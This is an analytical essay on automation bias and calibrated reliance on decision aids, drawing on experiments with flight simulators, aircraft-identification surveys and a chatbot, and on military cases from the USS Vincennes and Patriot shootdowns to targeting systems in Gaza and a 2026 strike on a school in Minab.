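Complacency is checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It is a monitoring habit that may do no harm for months. Automation bias occurs in particular decisions, when someone follows a system's output rather than their own checking. The two overlap, but automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when an officer checks the raw radar data, sees that they contradict the system's label, and goes with the label anyway. Dekker and Hollnagel criticize complacency as a folk model, and the criticism is fair unless the person using the term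 can state how much checking would have been enough.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the commander fires at the overdue transport because the screen shows "hostile". In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the radar operator might fail to report a small drone that crosses the raw radar display without setting off the classifier.

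When the system does give advice, there are four possible results:

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (commission error) | Correct rejection |

Calibrated reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice in most decisions. Rejecting good advice once does not establish algorithm aversion, because anyone who checks advice will sometimes make that mistake. The term fits a person who keeps rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results.

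### When checking makes things worse

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the rate at which people follow its correct advice, and *w* the rate at which they follow its wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, so the accuracy of the person and the system together is

*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose a classifier labels about 900 of every 1,000 tracks correctly. If people accept 95% of the correct labels (*c* = 0.95), they keep 855 and wrongly reject 45. If they follow 60% of the 100 wrong labels (*w* = 0.60), they catch 40. Together, the people and the classifier get 895 tracks right, an accuracy of 0.895, which is slightly worse than if the people had accepted every label. If they follow only 30% of the wrong labels, they catch 70 and accuracy rises to 0.925.

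Checking beats blind acceptance only when the errors people catch outnumber the correct answers they reject, that is, when (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) is greater than *a*(1 − *c*). In this example, *w* has to be below 0.55. The condition gets much harder to meet as systems improve. If the classifier is right 99% of the time and *c* is still 0.95, people reject about 50 correct labels in 1,000 and have only ten errors to catch. This may help explain the research Lushenko cites, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

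The formula counts every mistake equally, which a commander should not do. If the 40 caught errors were friendly aircraft labelled "hostile", and the 45 mistaken rejections only delayed an identification, then 0.895 is a much better result than 0.900.

A system's accuracy can also mislead people about how much to trust a particular alarm. Suppose 2% of aircraft tracks are hostile, and a classifier detects 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile, and the classifier flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 that are not hostile, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28%, are correct.

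An officer who doubts most of these alarms may look averse to algorithms but is judging the alarms correctly. Ignoring them would still be disastrous, because they include 19 of the 20 hostile aircraft. The officer can be far more confident when the classifier does not flag a track, since 931 of the 932 unflagged tracks are harmless. The remaining one is hostile, and an officer who relies on the classifier could make an omission error by failing to act on it.

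The same problem affects the classifier's score for track 7. If its developers derived "hostile, 0.87" from data in which half the aircraft were hostile, the same evidence would mean only about a 12% chance that track 7 is hostile in airspace where 2% of aircraft are.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were writing about automation bias by 1996. Much subsequent work builds on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

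Eighty students completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that signalled when to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of 100 events, no prompt for six, and a wrong instruction for six.

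The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The figure of 6.0 comes from subtracting the other entries in its column from the total.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not mention | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not mention, compared with 3% for people without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the disparity should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. That concern is fair given the middle rows of the table, but the bottom row shows that the aid still helped overall. Whether to install it therefore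 depends on how much worse it is to miss one of the 12 events than one of the 88.

The aid was right about 88% of events, and people who used it got 88.7% right. On balance, their own judgment made them barely more accurate than if they had accepted all of the aid's answers.

On average, participants underrated the aid. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable, both at mentioning events and at giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. So people can trust a system less than it deserves and still rely on it too much in the cases that matter. Participants who made more errors of either kind were also more likely to believe that the aid made them more accurate, and to say that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. These are correlations, but participants may have divided the work by leaving the gauges to the aid while they handled the joystick.

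### Identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Respondents learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could accept or ignore it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

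People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, according to a statistical model. The chance was 25% among people with more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

The pattern is plausible, but it describes switching, not error. A respondent who corrected a mistake after good advice raised the curve as much as one who was misled by bad advice. The falling end of the curve also describes few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and only 25 gave fully correct answers to both questions about AI.

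In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted errors, using the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture.

Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI's advice in 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The headline rates are about half as high, at 3.9% and 9.0%. However, the 3.9% is 20 out of 516, and 516 is roughly the number of all easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

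The result for correct advice needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, again as a share of all trials. About half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe. The study seems to have counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as averse, including people who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

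A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. If their first answers in the easier trials were equally accurate, the counts imply the following:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that wrong advice changed | 10% | 35% |
| Wrong first answers that correct advice changed | 49% | 20% |

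On this assumption, the cadets were better at both using good advice and resisting bad advice, and the finding that both groups were equally averse would result from the counting method. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the real figures will be different. Splitting the trials by whether the first answer was right would settle the question.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in warfighting, decision-making and AI probably helped, but they do not claim to have proved it. West Point also selects its students. Of the cadets, 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. The design could detect only commission errors, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice. The cadets were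 about 22 years old and were answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, so the study is weak evidence about experienced commanders in a war.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging because paying attention to how well a system has been tested is a large part of calibrated reliance. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

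### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more senior people, officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, varying several features of the descriptions he showed them at once to estimate how much each feature affected their answers. The officers reported more trust in AI for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal, precise and under some human control. International oversight also raised their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success.

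Related work by the same researcher suggests under-trust. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI. Lushenko (2024), an article with the same title, reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in an imagined war against a near-equal opponent.

These answers count against the idea that officers will defer to any machine, but they do not show that officers would catch a machine's mistakes. The students in the flight simulator also doubted their aid but followed most of its wrong instructions. An officer filling in a questionnaire has time to think about oversight and civilian harm, while the air-defence commander has about three minutes to decide whether to fire. Lushenko also notes that people may trust AI because they see others using it, and that leaders shape what their subordinates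 adopt. A general who praises a system could therefore increase reliance on it without changing anyone's private opinion.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Many staff officers now use language models, and this use is optional. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this kind of use in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved short puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. Some had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the questions. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short justification.

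In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it. They were more confident on average (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

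These effects are large, but "surrender" makes people's behaviour sound less reasonable than it was. The two figures average about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone. If their behaviour stayed the same, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Relying on a well-known chatbot is sensible for people who find a puzzle hard and expect the chatbot to solve it. The danger for a headquarters is greater when its staff would usually have been right without the software, because wrong advice can then overturn more correct judgements.

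The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit as without it (72% and 75%). The time limit seems to have harmed people's own reasoning more than it changed how they treated advice. This is only partly reassuring, because people who reason less well are also less able to check advice.

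As in the flight simulator, people who trusted the software more were more prone to over-reliance. In both chatbot experiments, they were more likely to follow the AI's answers, clearly including wrong ones in the first experiment. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected the trust people reported.

### Why a better system can draw more automation bias

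A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One reason is that checks on a more accurate system find fewer errors. If each check takes a minute, an officer who checks every output will find an error about every ten minutes when the system is 90% accurate and about every 100 minutes when it is 99% accurate. The officer has other work to do, so checking less is partly reasonable.

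People also learn less from experience about how a system fails when it rarely fails. If a system is 99% accurate, an officer who handles 50 tracks in a shift has a 60% chance of encountering no errors. After a few such shifts, the officer may know that the system can fail, as the students in the simulator did, but not know what a failure looks like.

Automation bias can rise without causing more harm. Suppose people follow 30% of the wrong advice from a system that is right 90% of the time, and 80% of the wrong advice from one that is right 99% of the time. They would follow 3 wrong recommendations per 100 cases with the first system but only 0.8 with the second, so a commander should normally prefer the second.

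That conclusion depends on the errors staying rare. An enemy who discovers what kind of track fools the classifier can send many tracks of that kind. If the classifier's accuracy fell to 50% during an attack and people still followed 80% of its wrong advice, they would be wrong 40 times in 100. Following the advice so readily, though efficient on ordinary days, would then be dangerous, and people would have had no reason to expect this from their recent experience.

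Kahn and colleagues attribute automation bias mainly to human factors and training. Training probably matters, but even a well-trained officer with too many tracks would have to leave some outputs unchecked.

### Testing the remedies

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and organisational processes. Any such measure has to help people reject wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. When a system is right 90% of the time, a one-point drop in how often people accept right advice cancels out a nine-point rise in how often they reject wrong advice. A trial that reports only the errors people caught can therefore mistake general suspicion for good judgment. Explanations can fail in the opposite way, by leading people to accept more of the right advice while they still accept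 most of the wrong advice.

Some direct evidence supports **training**. In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students used the flight simulator, alone or in pairs. The experimenters first told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. They told a third group that they had to check too, and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively.

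Teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of the warning, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. The experiment measured only these two kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether the training also made people ignore correct instructions.

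Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might increase reliance by moving people from no knowledge to a little. But the curve compares different people at one time, and the survey didn't include a course. A military academy could test this fairly cheaply by giving cadets the aircraft task before and after their first AI course.

**Exposure to failures** should help people who have never seen a system go wrong, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Lyell and Coiera's finding about automation of varying accuracy fits the idea, as does Shaw and Nave's third experiment. In that experiment, one group was paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but still followed some. Because the group received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped.

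People also have to find out that a failure has occurred. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants received several wrong answers and stayed confident because nothing revealed the mistakes. A headquarters may not learn for weeks, or ever, whether an identification was right, so it would need exercises with planted errors and a prompt debriefing.

The planted errors have to be realistic. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. If the classifier failed on every third track in an exercise, officers would learn to ignore it. Showing them several aircraft with broken transponders among many ordinary tracks would be more useful, because they would learn which cases to doubt.

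**Judging before seeing the advice** lets a person form an opinion that the system has not influenced. Suppose the identification officer is right about 90% of tracks, the classifier is right about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 14% of tracks, so the cell knows which ones to check, and both will be wrong on only 0.5%. If the officer sees the label first, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right, because the officer may simply have adopted it. But in practice, mistakes are rarely unrelated. A silent transponder, for example, could lead both to the same wrong answer with high confidence.

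The aircraft surveys cannot show whether answering before seeing the advice helps, because every respondent answered first and there was no comparison group. Respondents changed relatively few answers after wrong advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the two tasks were very different. Committing to an answer may also make people cling to it, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A proper test would show the advice first to a randomly chosen half of the participants and report how both halves treated right and wrong advice.

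In Skitka's experiment, ordering people to verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. The pairs shared responsibility for monitoring, but the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, much as a second officer in a headquarters has other work.

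This seems to conflict with a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite for the view that the most effective designs promote independent verification. Both findings can be right if the effect of a check depends on what it requires. Anyone can dismiss the word "Verify" without looking at a gauge. If the identification officer had to enter the last code that track 7 sent, the check would be harder to complete without looking, and in this case the code would be a good reason to doubt the label. Entering a code would also take time on every track, so the cell might require it only before firing or when the officer and the classifier disagree.

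Another way to try to make people check automation is to hold them responsible for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

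The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected evidence that was not there. Similarly, a commander may sincerely but mistakenly say after an engagement that the radar data matched the label. Trials of these remedies should therefore record what people opened, asked and looked at, because their own accounts of how carefully they checked may be wrong.

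## Cases from military operations

Like the pilots who remembered seeing evidence that was not there, several crew members of the American cruiser Vincennes remembered that the aircraft they shot down in 1988 had been descending towards them. The ship's recordings show that it climbed until their missiles hit it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and Iranian fighters both used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

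*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the official investigation, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the information in Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, and compared it with what the crew reported. It supports neither the accounts that say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored it, nor those that say Aegis mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter.

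| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending in the last minute |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Also mode II, code 1100 |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | Increasing; one operator recalled 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Turning off the route into an attack position |
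| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 |

All aircraft can reply in mode III, but only military aircraft use mode II, and the crew had intelligence linking code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The Aegis data were therefore consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

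A crew member had added the "F-14" label that appeared on the large screens in front of the captain, which may explain why accounts of what "the system" showed differ so much. These screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to read the figures on a smaller display at his own console to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

The F-14 label began with a mode II reply on a separate device for challenging aircraft. The device's range setting did not follow the aircraft an operator selected on the screen. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device still covered the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator challenged the airliner again and got only mode III, but the label remained.

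The altitude error is stranger, because the crew had been giving the correct altitude in their radio warnings to the aircraft, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking his display. He told investigators that data to him "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he considered reliable.

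Several people had reason to doubt that the aircraft was a fighter. One officer in the operations room stood up and said that it might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members saw the aircraft climbing and recognised it as a "Haj flight", their nickname for the regular service. They said they told the ship's tactical officer, who did not recall it. The frigate's captain also judged the aircraft harmless, although partly because he thought an F-14 could do little to a ship. None of this changed the assessment on the Vincennes, which had taken tactical control of the Sides about two minutes earlier.

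The crew's expectations were reasonable but led them towards the wrong identification. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The crew also found the pilot's silence suspicious. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressed to.

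This was a failure of team awareness as well as of individual perception. The captain needed to know the aircraft's altitude and relied on a chain of people to tell him. The large screens showed everyone the same wrong label for the aircraft but not its altitude, which would have cast doubt on the label. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to those screens and investigating how to make the device used to challenge aircraft follow the selected one. These changes to the equipment are more useful than telling crews to be more aware.

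Endsley reads the case as a sound rule applied to a false belief. But Crowe argued in his endorsement that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If so, removing the false belief would not have changed the captain's response unless someone had also recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. His view fits the captain's behaviour better. The captain's adviser had asked to fire at 20 miles, but the captain waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He might have waited again if he had known that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty himself wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

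Investigators never established why the altitude reports were wrong. The coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or he may have reported only the range, which others took for altitude. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. This describes the error well but does not explain why he made it and the crew of the Sides, who faced the same general threat, did not.

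### Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war

The Vincennes crew would have done better to check their system's data, but in the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the system misclassified the aircraft. On 23 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

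In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry, which reported that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were based on many such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its airfield could meet them.

The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile. They challenged it electronically, got no valid reply and had about a minute to decide. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for another mode that might have identified the aircraft, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. People elsewhere knew that British aircraft were returning to the base, but the crew had no quick way to check the symbol against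 that information.

In Endsley's terms, the crew had roughly correct level 1 awareness, since the track's position and movement were real. Their mistake was at level 2 and came from software that had already interpreted the data. According to the board, the track's classification would probably have changed if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The same is true of the overdue transport in the air-defence example, and a display that showed how long a decision could safely wait would help in both cases. However, the Patriot crew had only about a minute, and an officer who believes a missile is coming has good reason not to wait that long.

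In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study of Patriot. It found that identification equipment had often performed poorly, that the air-defence network passed too little information between its parts, and that Patriot operated largely automatically with crews trained to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays and training.

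The study also explained why rare errors mattered. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot units were in the field, so units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If units misclassified and fired on a friendly aircraft once in every million observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average. Iraq launched very few missiles by comparison. Even with a system that had an excellent test record, a crew could therefore be more likely to face a false alarm than a particular kind of real attack.

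Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado case. The crew acted on wrong output, but they also checked it by challenging the track, and that check failed for a separate reason. Distributed awareness explains more, because the knowledge needed to correct the label existed outside the battery, which lacked the connections to receive it.

Much less is public about the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The Patriot system apparently mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The published summary does not show how often other crews saw a wrong classification and correctly held fire, so readers cannot tell from it whether trusting the software was usually a mistake.

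### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Official inquiries established what the equipment did in the Vincennes and Patriot cases, but what the Israeli systems did is still disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it had reportedly marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

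The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the report's description of this review as a "rubber stamp" and its claim that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. But the 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check of a sample, and its meaning depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

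The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It had been more open about Gospel, which it described in 2023 as a tool for producing targets quickly.

Part of this disagreement may be about words, since software that combines several sources and sorts people by how well they match a profile could be called either a database or a prediction system. The disagreement about checking is more substantial. Twenty seconds may be enough to compare a name with a file that somebody else has examined carefully, but it is not enough to examine the intelligence independently. The public record does not show how many targets got the quick review and how many got the full one.

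If the officers' account is right, the reviewer knew that a system had marked a man but very little about why. The reviewer had the system's level 2 conclusion and almost none of the level 1 facts. The same report described another tool that signalled when a marked man had gone home. Hours could pass before the strike, and he might have left by then. In that case the strike would rest on outdated level 1 information, even if the list of militants were perfectly accurate.

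Commanders also decided how to use the scores. Lowering the score at which someone counts as a target adds people with weaker evidence against them, even if the software does not change. One officer told +972 that the number of targets depended on the threshold they set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The officer said that when they lowered it, the system also marked police and civil-defence workers.

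Another threshold limited how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. The +972 report said that the army had permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it still followed the law.

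If this later reporting is accurate, commanders bear more of the responsibility. An officer might approve a strike knowing exactly who was in the building, which of them was a militant and how many others would probably die. Those deaths would result from a decision about acceptable harm, not from poor situation awareness or automation bias. AI would still matter, because more people die under a permissive rule when software can supply enough targets to apply it on a large scale.

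Nobody outside the military has been able to match a list of scores with a list of strikes and their results. Without that match, outsiders cannot separate deaths caused by wrong identifications from deaths that commanders had expected and accepted.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article is a Bloomberg account published by the Los Angeles Times, and it relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

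The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games. American records still listed the building as a military facility.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst had noticed the change and wrote about it in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

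In 2026 someone entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the strikes, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Investigators could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Central Command and Palantir could therefore each assume that the other was responsible for checking the data.

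Many people have gone further and claimed that Maven nominated the school. The Los Angeles Times account says only that the site "emerged" as a recommended target after going into Maven. It does not identify what or who recommended it. The main claims have very different support:

| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| The targeting data were out of date | Strong: officials say so, and satellite pictures show the changes |
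| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Maven nominated the school | Unproven |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence; Palantir denies it |

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. Maven could still have ranked the school highly as a target without doing either. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists, including judging how targets fitted the operation's aims, from hours to minutes. This makes it plausible that Maven helped to rank the school, but does not prove it.

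The answer matters for judging Maven, but less for explaining the strike. A careful human planner who trusted the same database would also have taken the site for a Guard facility on the first day of a campaign against the Guard's navy. The error entered the process through stale data and stayed there through a failure of distributed awareness, because the analyst's remark never reached the database. Automation bias could explain why some staff did not look for the error. If so, they made an omission error by treating the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound.

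The pace of the war probably made a late correction less likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Civilian-harm reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and officials do not know whether one would have caught the change. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the reviews after 2019, which took place before the war, also missed it.

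Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, but the number of anomalies caught does not show how many the software missed. The software can also find a remark like the analyst's only if someone has connected it to the tool that contains the remark. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to check the data before now have more reason to expect it, so they may check the data themselves even less often.

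UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the US elections at the earliest. Officials have said for months that the investigation is nearly complete, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but leaves open when an investigation counts as complete.

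### The false report on a Chinese ship

Unlike the database entry for the Minab school, which had once been true, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military a few weeks later was apparently false from the start. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to board the ship. According to Keating's summary of the CNN story, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source thought that the incident had "almost started a war".

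The claim's uncertainty could have been lost at any of several handovers, the first of which was from the AI to the analyst. Keating notes that the public account does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion. The software might have misread a document, drawn a bad inference or invented a fact. A language model can state any of these errors as confidently as a correct answer, so the analyst may have seen no sign that the claim was doubtful.

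The analyst's conclusion then became an intelligence report, and readers of such a report expect somebody to have weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on uncertainty or question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin. Her explanation of what happened is plausible, but she was comparing the case with her own experience, not describing evidence from it.

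The report then went to people across the military. If several offices repeated it, they could seem to agree independently, although they all depended on one analyst. Finally, planners had to decide how to board the ship. Their work on routes and aircraft would have made the operation more detailed without adding any evidence about whether the cargo was there.

In an invented example, each person changes the wording only slightly. An AI tool outputs "the cargo may include controlled components". An analyst writes "the cargo probably includes nuclear components", a briefer says "the ship is carrying nuclear components", and a planner asks how soon a team can board. Nobody has told an obvious lie, but the planner now treats the nuclear cargo as certain. If the report had to include the original document and the exact AI output, the briefer could at least see where the wording had changed.

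The operation stopped because someone discovered the error, but the published accounts do not establish who or how. If a required check of the source caught it, the safeguards worked, although dangerously late. If someone happened to recognise the ship or its cargo, the outcome depended on luck. The two possibilities call for different responses, and the fact that nobody boarded the ship does not show which one happened.

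Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if he or she accepted the AI's answer without checking it, but it fits the people who came later less well. Some of them may not have known that AI was involved, and were trusting a colleague's report as they normally would. Warning all of them about automation bias would do little good unless the report also showed which statements had come from AI.

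### What the case evidence can show

Cases can disprove general claims. The Vincennes case, for example, shows that accurate sensors do not guarantee an accurate picture of the situation, since every sensor reading of the airliner's altitude was close to right. But all five cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures occur or how many mistakes the same systems prevented. To compare AI with older methods, researchers would also need records of routine operations.

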